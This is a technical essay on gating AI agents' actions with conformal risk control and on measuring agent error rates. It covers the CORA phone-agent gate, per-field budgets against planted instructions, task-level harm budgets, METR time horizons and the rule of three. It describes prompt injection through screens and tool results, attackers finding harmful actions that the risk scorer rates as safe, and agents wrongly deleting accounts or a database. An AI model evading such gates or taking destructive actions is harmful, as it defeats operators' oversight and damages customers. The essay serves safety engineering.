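*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses the size of a prediction set to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists possible next actions, and conformal prediction narrows the list. If one option is left, the robot goes ahead, and otherwise it asks. For example, a robot that has to put a bowl in the microwave and sees more than one should ask which bowl is meant, because the wrong one could start a fire. KnowNo limits how often the narrowed list leaves out the right option. Conformal risk control can limit other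 kinds of loss, including harm from executed actions.

### Choosing the cut-off

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n past actions that the agent proposed and that the risk model didn't see in training.
2. Score each one, and have somebody label it harmful or harmless.
3. For any possible cut-off, count the harmful actions that score at or below it. These are the ones the agent would have executed.
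4. Choose the loosest cut-off for which (harmful executed cases + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

With 999 labelled deletions and a budget of 1%, the number of harmful deletions plus one can be at most 10, so the company can allow nine. It goes up the list from the lowest score and stops just before the tenth harmful deletion.

A set of n cases can support a budget as small as 1/(n + 1), but only if the agent would have executed none of the harmful ones.

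| Budget α | Fewest cases needed | Harmful executions allowed in 999 cases | Harmful executions allowed in 9,999 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | No cut-off qualifies | 0 |

If no cut-off qualifies, the agent has to abstain from everything.

With a 1% budget, the procedure would let the support agent carry out every deletion, because only 0.1% of its deletions are wrong and 999 of them contain about one error. A budget of 0.01% would cut the wrong deletions from 73 a year to about seven. But the company would need at least 9,999 labelled deletions, or 50 days' worth, and these would contain about ten errors. The cut-off would have to be below the scores of all ten, so if the risk model gave even one of them a low score, most of the correct deletions would also go to a reviewer.

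The proof treats the added 1 as the next deletion, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If that deletion resembles the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 cases. If a cut-off allows at most ten harmful executions among the 1,000, the chance that the next deletion is one of them is at most 1%. The company can't look at the new case before setting its cut-off, so it counts that case as harmful. Its cut-off is therefore at least as strict as the one it would choose if it could look. A stricter cut-off never adds harmful executions, so the 1% limit still holds.

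The proof requires only that the risk model produce a score. A poor model still meets the budget, but it sends more correct actions to a person.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 1% is an average over both the next case and the random draw of past cases that set the cut-off, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. An operator usually calibrates once, with one set of cases, and the actual rate with that set may be higher than 1%.

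Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that marks polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the average fraction of each polyp it missed. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so a large share of the splits probably went over 10%.

The same is true of the 999 deletions. If the cases are independent and the agent makes enough errors to reach the budget, the cut-off's long-run rate of harmful executions is above 1% in about 46% of calibrations and above roughly 1.6% in 5% of them. A company that wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% can allow only four harmful executions among the 999, instead of the nine that the ordinary rule allows.

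A 1% budget caps the average risk across actions, so the risk of a single action can be much higher. If 1% of customers share an account with a relative, the agent can wrongly delete every one of those accounts and stay within the budget. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for its own method. An average is useful for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but is less informative about a single decision.

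### CORA, a gate for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A mistaken tap can send money, share a private photo or grant an app access to someone's contacts. CORA leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action before the phone carries it out.

Its risk model, the Guardian, receives the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It needs the action as well as the screen because the same screen may contain both "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". Feng and colleagues built it from a 9-billion-parameter phone model and trained it on 1,588 examples, giving harmful ones three times the weight. Conformal risk control then sets the cut-off using separate data.

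Rejected actions go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which writes a short explanation, names the type of harm, and decides whether to abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or tell the agent to reconsider. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen only as evidence, so that a pop-up can't change the agent's instructions.

To test CORA, they wrote Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 ordinary tasks. The harmful tasks are split evenly between users who ask for something harmful, instructions planted on the screen, and honest mistakes by the agent. The results on those 150 tasks include:

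| | Steps both harmful and executed, as a share of all steps | Harmful share of executed steps | "Goal achievement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 0.34% | 37.50% |
| AutoGLM, no gate | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.44% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.47% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.46% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.80% |

The appendix defines "goal achievement", the last column, as the share of steps that the agent executed, whether or not it finished the task. CORA's main advantage, its large gain in this column, therefore means that it let more steps through. Executed harmful steps made up a slightly larger share of all steps with CORA than with AutoGLM alone, but a smaller share of executed steps.

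The table's figures are also inconsistent. The executed steps are a subset of all steps, so the second column can't be lower than the first, but it is lower for GPT-5 mini and the keyword rules. At least some of the figures must come from a different calculation than the one in the appendix, and small differences between the methods don't mean much.

CORA interrupted selectively, calling the Diagnostician at 19.23% of steps in the harmful tasks and 0.42% in the ordinary ones. On MobileRisk, another benchmark, it caught 76% of the dangerous cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. On 20 harmless tasks from a third benchmark, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM alone completed six, a difference too small to be strong evidence of an improvement.

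In a separate test on 1,075 steps with a 5% budget, the procedure chose a cut-off of 0.952. The agent executed 89.95% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed, which is within the budget. When the Diagnostician could also release rejected actions, the share of steps executed rose to 93.30%, and the share both harmful and executed rose to 5.67%, which is over the budget. If both results describe the same 1,075 steps, the Diagnostician let through 36 more actions, 35 of them harmful. The guarantee covers only the Guardian's cut-off, so an operator who adds anything else that can release a rejected action has to include it in the calibration.

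### Proposed and executed actions

Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula divides harmful executions by all the actions the agent proposed, including those the gate rejected, so the actual guarantee is weaker. If the gate lets through only 20% of proposals, a 1% budget allows 1 harmful execution per 100 proposals, which is 5% of the 20 actions executed.

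The gap is small when the agent executes nearly everything and large when the gate is strict, as it probably would be for dangerous actions. An operator who wants at most 1% of executed actions to be harmful, and is confident that the gate will let through at least 20% of actions, can set the budget to 0.2%. This requires at least 499 labelled cases, compared with 99 for a budget of 1%.

The standard method can't be calibrated directly on the harmful share of executed actions. Suppose an agent proposes ten actions and only the one with the second-lowest score is harmful. If the cut-off lets through the two lowest-scoring actions, the harmful share is 50%, but if it lets through all ten, the share is 10%. Loosening the cut-off lowers the measured risk, so the last step of the method's proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when losses can fall in this way, the method may exceed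 its risk budget by almost any amount.

Two 2026 papers address this problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* splits the original proof into two parts: a loss that moves in only one direction makes the procedure stable, and stability keeps the risk within the budget. Other losses can therefore qualify if something else makes the procedure stable.

Prinster and colleagues start from the safest cut-off, loosen it gradually and stop the first time the estimated risk exceeds the budget, even if it would fall again later. This guarantees a risk of at most α + Kε, where α is the budget, K is how sharply the loss can change as the cut-off moves, and ε is how far the chosen cut-off moves, on average, when one calibration case replaces another. They tested the method on medical answers from a language model, removing doubtful claims to limit the share of the remaining claims that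 were false. It stayed within the budget and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The guarantee is harder to apply to a single decision to execute an action, because the theorem assumes a loss that changes smoothly with the cut-off, and the loss from such a decision jumps from 0 to 1.

### A budget for each kind of field

If the company sets a single 1% error limit for the 20,000 actions its support agent takes each day, the agent can get all 200 of its deletions wrong and still stay within the limit.

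The same thing can happen inside a single tool call. When an agent sends an email, text from a web page may reasonably end up in the body, but it shouldn't determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) sorts fields by role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. In the paper's tests, about 12% of all fields were targets, so a 1% budget for all fields can allow outside text to change about 8% of the targets (1%/0.12). On one benchmark of planted instructions, only 2.9% of fields were affected, well within the 10% overall budget, yet the gate let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

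To fix this, they run the same procedure separately for each role, each with its own cases, cut-off and budget. They tested it on recorded runs of six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a 1% budget for targets, attackers' values got through in no more than 0.3% of target fields for any model.

Setting a separate error budget for each kind of field requires separate calibration data for each. Depending on the model, there were 145 to 531 target fields for calibration, which is enough for a 1% budget. But no random split had more than 22 credential fields for calibration, and some had none. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the guarantee applies to the three together and not to credentials alone. Kinds of action that are both rare and dangerous will often have too little data for a separate budget.

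The protection reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. With no defence, the agents completed 35.1% of tasks and 39.7% of attacks succeeded. With a budget for each role, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the gate rejected suspicious calls, or 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. The gate also interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields. These figures come from replaying old runs, so the agents could not try another approach after a rejection. A live agent might do better.

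It isn't clear how much of the safety came from the conformal method. When Rahman and colleagues kept their cut-offs fixed and tested them on new attacks and models, ordinary cut-offs for each role did as well as conformal ones, and both stayed within a 2% budget in every test. After they recalibrated on new data, the conformal correction raised the share of tests within the budget from 89.4% to 97.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from treating an email's recipient differently from its text, which an operator can do without any statistics.

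### Harm from several steps together

A gate that checks each step separately can miss a disclosure that takes several steps, such as reading a private file and later emailing part of it to an outsider.

A low rate of harm per step can also be misleading when tasks are long. If an agent takes 50 steps and one of them leaks a password, only 2% of its steps are harmful, but the task as a whole has still caused harm. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with two small models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results may contain planted instructions. A gate calibrated to keep the rate per step within 5% held it to 2.7% for one model. Yet harm occurred in 13.3% of that model's tasks, the same share as with no gate.

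Yu and colleagues therefore use the whole task as the unit. They list in advance the events that count as harm, such as private data reaching an outside address. For each possible cut-off, they replay past tasks up to the first action the gate would reject, and check whether any listed event had already happened. They then choose the loosest cut-off for which (tasks with harm + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, where n is now the number of tasks. This method allows the steps within a task to depend on each other in any way, but a 0.01% budget now requires 9,999 labelled tasks rather than 9,999 labelled actions.

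With a 5% harm budget, the gates kept the average rate of harm below 5% for both models. The gates reduced one model's task completion rate from 43.6% to about 17% and stopped nearly all of the other model's tasks.

To reduce needless stops, G-CARB also gives the risk scorer only the earlier steps that connect to the proposed action. If the agent read a private file for one job and is now emailing a public document for another, the file is irrelevant. But on AgentDojo, a random selection of the same number of earlier steps worked about as well, probably because the scorer adds risk for any private record it receives, connected or not. Selecting connected steps helped only in artificial tests. In one, G-CARB stopped every leak and no harmless tasks, while random selection stopped two-thirds of the harmless tasks.

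The replay is valid only if the gate does not intervene before it stops the agent permanently. If the gate triggers a question and then lets the agent continue, as CORA does, the agent may behave differently afterward, and the old records no longer show what would have happened. The operator would have to collect new records with the gate in place.

### Replacing a safe agent with a better one

An operator that has collected thousands of cases for one version of an agent will eventually want to install another. The new version may act in situations where the old one did not, so the old cases don't directly show how often it will do harm.

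Prinster and colleagues introduce conformal policy control, which uses the old agent's records to set how far the new agent's behavior may depart from the old one's. Suppose the old support agent, given a vague request, deletes the account 1% of the time and asks the customer 99% of the time, while the new one deletes 20% of the time and asks 80% of the time. The method caps the probability of each action at β times its old probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 3, the new agent's probability of deleting the account falls from 20% to 3%, which becomes 3.6% after rescaling. As β increases, the resulting behavior shifts from nearly the old agent's to nearly the new one's.

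To choose β, the operator reweights the old records. If the mixed agent deletes 3.6 times as often as the old one in such cases, each wrong deletion on record counts 3.6 times. The operator then raises β step by step and stops before the estimated harm, including a worst-case allowance for the next action, exceeds the budget. The guaranteed limit on harm is again α plus a term that grows if the choice of β depends heavily on any one record.

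The old agent must already be within the budget, and it must sometimes have taken each action that the new one might take. Reweighting therefore can't estimate the risk of a tool that the old agent never had. The operator also needs the probability that each agent gives to an action, which some model providers don't make available. The exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

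The paper does not test the method on agents that use office tools. In its closest experiment, a small language model designed strings of symbols as a stand-in for proteins. Without control, over 80% of the strings it proposed became invalid. Moderate control, with allowed failure rates above 60%, slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate is tolerable when a failure wastes one laboratory test, but the experiment provides little evidence about allowed rates of 1% or less.

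### When the assumptions fail

Every guarantee so far assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This fails if the company launches a new product, attracts a different kind of customer or changes the agent's instructions. Rahman and colleagues show that the risk is then at most α plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new situations. If that distance is 0.03, a 1% limit on risk may become 4%. Few operators would know this distance. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to past cases from the apps that a user opens most, but they don't claim that this restores the full guarantee.

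The usual answer is to recalibrate on recent cases, but the gate makes this harder because nobody finds out whether the actions it rejects would have done harm. If the company recalibrates only on executed actions, its sample leaves out the actions that the risk model scored as riskiest. The company also needs a person to investigate some of the rejected actions.

When cases depend on each other, a sample is effectively smaller than it looks. The support agent takes 20 actions on each request, so 9,999 actions come from about 500 requests. If one misunderstanding tends to spoil a whole request, those actions may carry no more information than 500 independent cases, which is enough for a budget of 0.2% but not 0.01%. Counting whole requests, as Yu and colleagues do with tasks, corrects for this unless the agent works from a wrong rule for an entire day, because then all of that day's requests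 fail together. Each day would then count as one case, and collecting 9,999 cases would take 27 years.

An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption of resemblance by looking for harmful actions that get low scores. Rahman and colleagues' risk score depends largely on whether a field repeats outside text word for word. When the attacker's value didn't appear word for word in that text, a simple cut-off set on ordinary attacks let attackers' values through in 4.8% of all target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, above the limit of 2%. After recalibration on the new attacks, their own method reduced this to 0.04%, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields. Recalibration also needs labelled examples of the new attack, so it can't protect the first victims.

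The method also assumes the labels are correct. If labelers miss half of the wrong deletions, a budget of 0.01% actually permits about 0.02%. It permits more if the risk model tends to rate the missed errors as safe, which seems likely because people and the model can both miss a subtle error. CORA's benchmark results rely on a language model as judge, and for two of the three types of harmful task, the judge's instructions are to assume an action is harmless when the evidence is insufficient. Yu and colleagues haven't checked their list of harmful events against human judgement, and the list can miss a leak if the agent rewords the secret.

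### Limits that don't rest on similar cases

Some of these problems come from relying on past frequencies to set a limit. One alternative is a Bayesian approach, which starts with a list of theories about when an action does harm, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in.

Suppose an AI agent is deciding whether to delete a customer account marked "inactive". Deletion is wrong 0.01% of the time if the label means that the customer asked to leave, but 90% of the time if it means that a payment failed. The company gives the second meaning a 2% chance, so on average the deletion has about a 1.8% chance of being wrong. A more cautious rule takes the highest probability of harm under any meaning that is still plausible, for example any with at least a 1% chance. Here that is 90%, so the agent should stop and find out what "inactive" means.

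This limit applies to one action and can work even if nobody has tried that action before. It also has some mathematical support. If the list includes the true theory with a starting weight of 10%, the chance that its weight ever falls below 0.1% as evidence comes in is at most 1%. Considering every theory with a weight above 0.1% will therefore rarely leave out the true one.

The calculation's weak point is its list of theories. If "inactive" has a third meaning that nobody thought of, the calculation may give a wrong answer with high confidence. A longer list makes that less likely, but also makes it more likely that some far-fetched theory predicts disaster and blocks a harmless action. Setting the limit of plausibility at 1% or 0.1% is a judgement, and nobody can write out and weigh all the theories that matter to an agent working on the open internet.

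Mathematical proof avoids probabilities. A developer can write the program around a model so that text from outside can never determine certain values, such as the account that receives a payment. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. It holds for every possible input, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for an unusual one. Proving it requires no labelled cases. Rahman and colleagues describe CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that enforce rules of this kind, and compare their own method with simplified imitations of both. The imitation of CaMeL let 1% of attacks succeed and completed 22% of tasks, more than twice as many as their own method completed when both rejected suspicious calls. The imitation also interfered with 44.8% of harmless fields, compared with 30.6% for their method.

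A proof covers only what somebody has defined precisely. The developer of an AI support agent could prove that it never deletes an account with a login in the past 90 days, provided the login records are right, but not that it deletes only the accounts customers want deleted. No formula defines what a customer with two accounts means by "delete my account".

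## Error rates over many actions, and what testing can show

A budget for single actions doesn't tell an operator how often a whole request, or a whole day, will go wrong. If each action is wrong with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then n actions are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For one of the support agent's 20-action requests, this is 1 − 0.999^20 = 1.98%, so about 20 requests a day contain an error. At the same p, an agent that needed 693 actions for a task would make at least one error half the time. To complete 99% of 1,000-action tasks without an error, it would need a p of about 1 in 100,000.

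The average number of errors is n × p whether or not the errors are independent, so wrong deletions still average one every five days. But the chance that a request contains at least one error depends on how much errors cluster in the same requests. If no request had more than one error, 2% of requests would contain one. If every request were either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 0.1% would contain errors, and the agent would get every action wrong in one request a day instead of making one mistake in each of 20 requests.

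Agents can fail less or more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research non-profit METR, found in a sample of failed runs that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them. If the support agent noticed and repaired half its errors before they did harm, about 1% of requests would be affected. But it can't repair a permanent deletion, and an error it doesn't notice tends to lead to others.

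### When errors come together

The support agent's wrong deletions could be separate slips, or they could all fall on the one day in 1,000 when every copy of it works from the same wrong rule. At $5,000 for each wrong deletion, a year of each pattern looks like this:

| | Separate slips | Wrong-rule days |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong deletions | 73 | 73 |
| Average loss | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| Chance of a year with none | practically zero | 69% |
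| Worst year in 20 | about 87 wrong, $435,000 | at least 400 wrong, $2 million |
| Worst day of the year | three or fewer wrong, in 98% of years | 200 wrong, in 31% of years |

Separate slips partly average out over a year, because an unlucky week usually has ordinary weeks around it, so a company can treat the loss from them as a running cost. Wrong-rule days don't average out within a year, since most years have none and a few have two. A company that faces them needs a reserve or insurance for a loss several times the average, but in seven years out of ten it will have no wrong-rule days and so see no sign of that need.

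Correlation also weakens a second check. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for judging a person and an AI system together. If a person spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory, an AI assistant spots 70%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the assistant instead misses every hazard that the person misses, together they miss 20%, and the assistant has added nothing. Radpour considers errors most dangerous when they become correlated, for example because people defer uncritically to a wrong output.

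### A constant rate of failure

METR has AI agents attempt software tasks that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate at different task lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent may finish a task much faster than a person would.

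Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. This is the formula for accumulated errors with minutes in place of actions. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

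One reason to expect such a pattern is that a long task may consist of many subtasks, any of which can sink the whole. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

horizon at q = 50% horizon × ln(q)/ln(0.5)

If the error rate is constant, a model's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. The study's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate predicts about three times shorter.

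Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6. Agents therefore do better than a constant rate would predict on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

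The curves can't show whether an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. If it were, an operator could concentrate its checks at the start. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent would complete 59% of one-hour tasks and 47% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that matched the one-hour result would give 35% for two-hour tasks. The overall failure rate seems to fall with time even though the rate within each task is constant.

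Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual kinds of curves can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much success depends on the task itself. Zhao used such runs and found no evidence that the rate falls. The estimates suggest that it rises for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. These results rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and a rising rate might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Operators don't yet have a good reason to relax their checks as a task goes on.

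### How far to trust the horizons

Measured horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 was first measured at about 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, a gap that puzzled Ord. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

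The suite was running out of tasks that the newest models fail. When few such tasks remain, small choices in the analysis matter more, and METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), notes in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

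The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

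A 50% horizon is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected if runs were independent. An agent that does the same few kinds of job every day may therefore be far more reliable on some of them than its average. Operators also have reason not to count on a second attempt, since an agent that fails a task once is often likely to fail it again.

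### From 50% to 99.9%

METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which reliable human times are harder to get. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because a 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred tasks, and a single faulty task could account for it.

Getting a figure requires extending a curve beyond the data, and the result depends on the curve. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The Weibull curve and the log-logistic curve that METR uses can each fit both figures exactly, but the constant rate can fit only one of them.

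| Success rate | Constant rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |

The two curves that agree at 50% and 80% differ by a factor of about four at 99.9%. Ord reports a larger gap on METR's data, where the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was a twentieth of the one from the log-logistic curve. Those two curves fit the data about equally well, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

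Still, every curve puts the 99.9% horizon hundreds or thousands of times below the 50% one. On this evidence, an agent that can do half of all day-long software tasks shouldn't be expected to do 999 out of 1,000 five-minute tasks. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, and Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months in the original plot. If both hold, then under the constant-rate model an agent would reach 99.9% success on tasks of a given length about three years after it reached 50%. Under the Weibull curve, it would take about four and a half years.

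None of this gives an agent's error rate on deletions. Most failures on a test suite are tasks the agent didn't solve, which may do no harm. An agent can also do harm while solving a task, as OpenAI's agent might have done on the Medicare portal if it had found its figures. The suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An operator that wants to know how often its agent deletes the wrong account has to test it on deletions.

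### The rule of three

Suppose the company watches n deletions and every one is right. The true error rate may still be above zero, since an agent with a small error rate will often get through n deletions without a mistake. The usual approach is to find the highest error rate that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

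| To show an error rate below | Clean deletions needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 41 years |

The rule needs adjusting for very small samples. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent that succeeds all six times could still have a failure rate of up to 39%.

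If the agent makes one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need 47,000 deletions instead of 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing the original test by making at least one error in 30,000 deletions.

Clean results are limited evidence about future errors. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n clean deletions, her probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large. So after 150 days without a wrong deletion, she would give roughly even odds of another 150.

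Where failures can kill, acceptable error rates are much lower, too low to confirm by testing before release. Road traffic in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. To show that a self-driving car does no worse than one death per 100 million miles, its maker would need to drive 300 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred test cars 30 years at 100,000 miles a year each. In critical aircraft systems, engineers aim for a failure rate on the order of one in a billion hours. Showing that a machine meets that rate would take a thousand of them, running day and night, about 340 years.

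### When clean results count for less

The rule of three only works if trials are independent. If the support agent's errors all come on wrong-rule days, its average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of 150 days in a row without a wrong-rule day is 0.999^150, or 86%. The company would then have 30,000 deletions without an error and would conclude that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000, when it was actually 1 in 1,000.

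Since a day's deletions succeed or fail together, each day counts as one trial, and 150 clean days show only that bad days make up less than 3/150, or 2%, of all days. To show that bad days are rarer than one in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 clean days, or just over eight years. Handling 2,000 deletions a day wouldn't shorten that time, because each day would still be one trial. Repeated runs of the same task have the same problem on a smaller scale, so 600 different requests run once each usually give a better estimate of the overall error rate than 100 requests run six times each.

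Changes to the agent are a more common problem. Each version is a different program, so an error-free record for one is only indirect evidence about the next. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 63 days later. A company that switched models that often would collect about 12,600 deletions between switches, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 4,200 if every deletion was correct. No version would be in use long enough for the company to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

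The company could stay on the old model, but it may make more mistakes, and the provider may retire it. A new instruction, a new tool or a different mix of customers can also change the error rate, even if the model stays the same. Rerunning old cases after each change takes little effort and will catch a large rise in the error rate, but it won't reveal new kinds of error that the old cases can't trigger.

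### Getting evidence faster

A company can run 30,000 simulated deletions in an afternoon. It can also concentrate on difficult cases, such as the ambiguous deletion requests with a 1.81% chance of error. In ordinary use, an agent that receives ten of these a day takes 100 days to reach 1,000. A simulator can produce 1,000 at once, and the 18 or so resulting errors are enough to estimate the rate and find out what went wrong. The company then weights the result by how common such requests are in ordinary use.

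The simulator's limits come from what its designers left out. They have to know that customers sometimes share accounts before they can write a test about it, and if they get the mix of cases wrong, the overall rate will be wrong too. There is some evidence on how performance differs outside controlled tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart, when extrapolated, greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can handle. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the scoring differ, but if the test result carried over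 directly, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would lead one to expect a success rate higher than 46% on tasks of two to four hours.

Near misses, errors that something stopped before they did harm, are more frequent than harmful errors and so give more data. Suppose the agent selects the wrong account in 1 of every 1,000 deletions, and a check of the last login catches 90% of these, leaving a harmful error rate of 1 in 10,000. In 30,000 deletions, the company would expect 30 wrong selections, three of them harmful. If the check caught 27 of the 30, its true catch rate is probably between 73% and 98%, which puts the harmful error rate between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 50,000. That range is wide, but the company can learn far more about where the weakness lies from all 30 errors than from the three harmful ones alone. Near misses don't help with failures that give no earlier sign, and PocketOS's agent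 deleted the database with a single command.

Evidence from before the test can also shorten it. If the company treats an earlier version's record as worth 20,000 clean deletions by the new one, it needs only 10,000 more to reach 30,000. But the 20,000 figure is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and the test can barely check it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the update introduced a defect, and that without one the error rate is 1 in 10,000. If the defect would make 1% of deletions wrong, 500 clean deletions reduce its probability from 5% to about 0.04%. If it would make 1 in 2,000 wrong, the same 500 deletions reduce its probability only to about 4%. A few days of testing will therefore reveal a defect that causes frequent errors, but the company's confidence about rare errors will still come almost entirely from what it believed beforehand.

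That belief is more justified when it is based on how the system works. For example, if a program outside the model blocks the deletion of any account with a login in the past 90 days, an engineer can inspect and test that program directly, and its track record still applies after the model is replaced.

With a staged release, the company gives the new version a small share of the work and increases it if nothing goes wrong. At 1% of requests, the agent makes two deletions a day, so a day of following a wrong rule costs $10,000 instead of $1 million. But evidence comes in a hundred times more slowly. A month without errors covers only 60 deletions, which gives an upper bound of 5% on the error rate. Each stage also has to last longer than customers take to complain, or the company will expand the release before it hears about any errors.

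The company can collect evidence faster by having the new version propose actions while the old one carries them out. This gives 200 comparisons a day at no risk to customers, and a person needs to review only the deletions on which the versions disagree. This method misses errors that both versions make, which may be many if both come from the same developer. It also works poorly for long tasks, because once the versions choose different steps, the new one sees only the results of the old one's choices, and the company can't observe what the new one's choices would have caused.

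## Limits on authority and human approval

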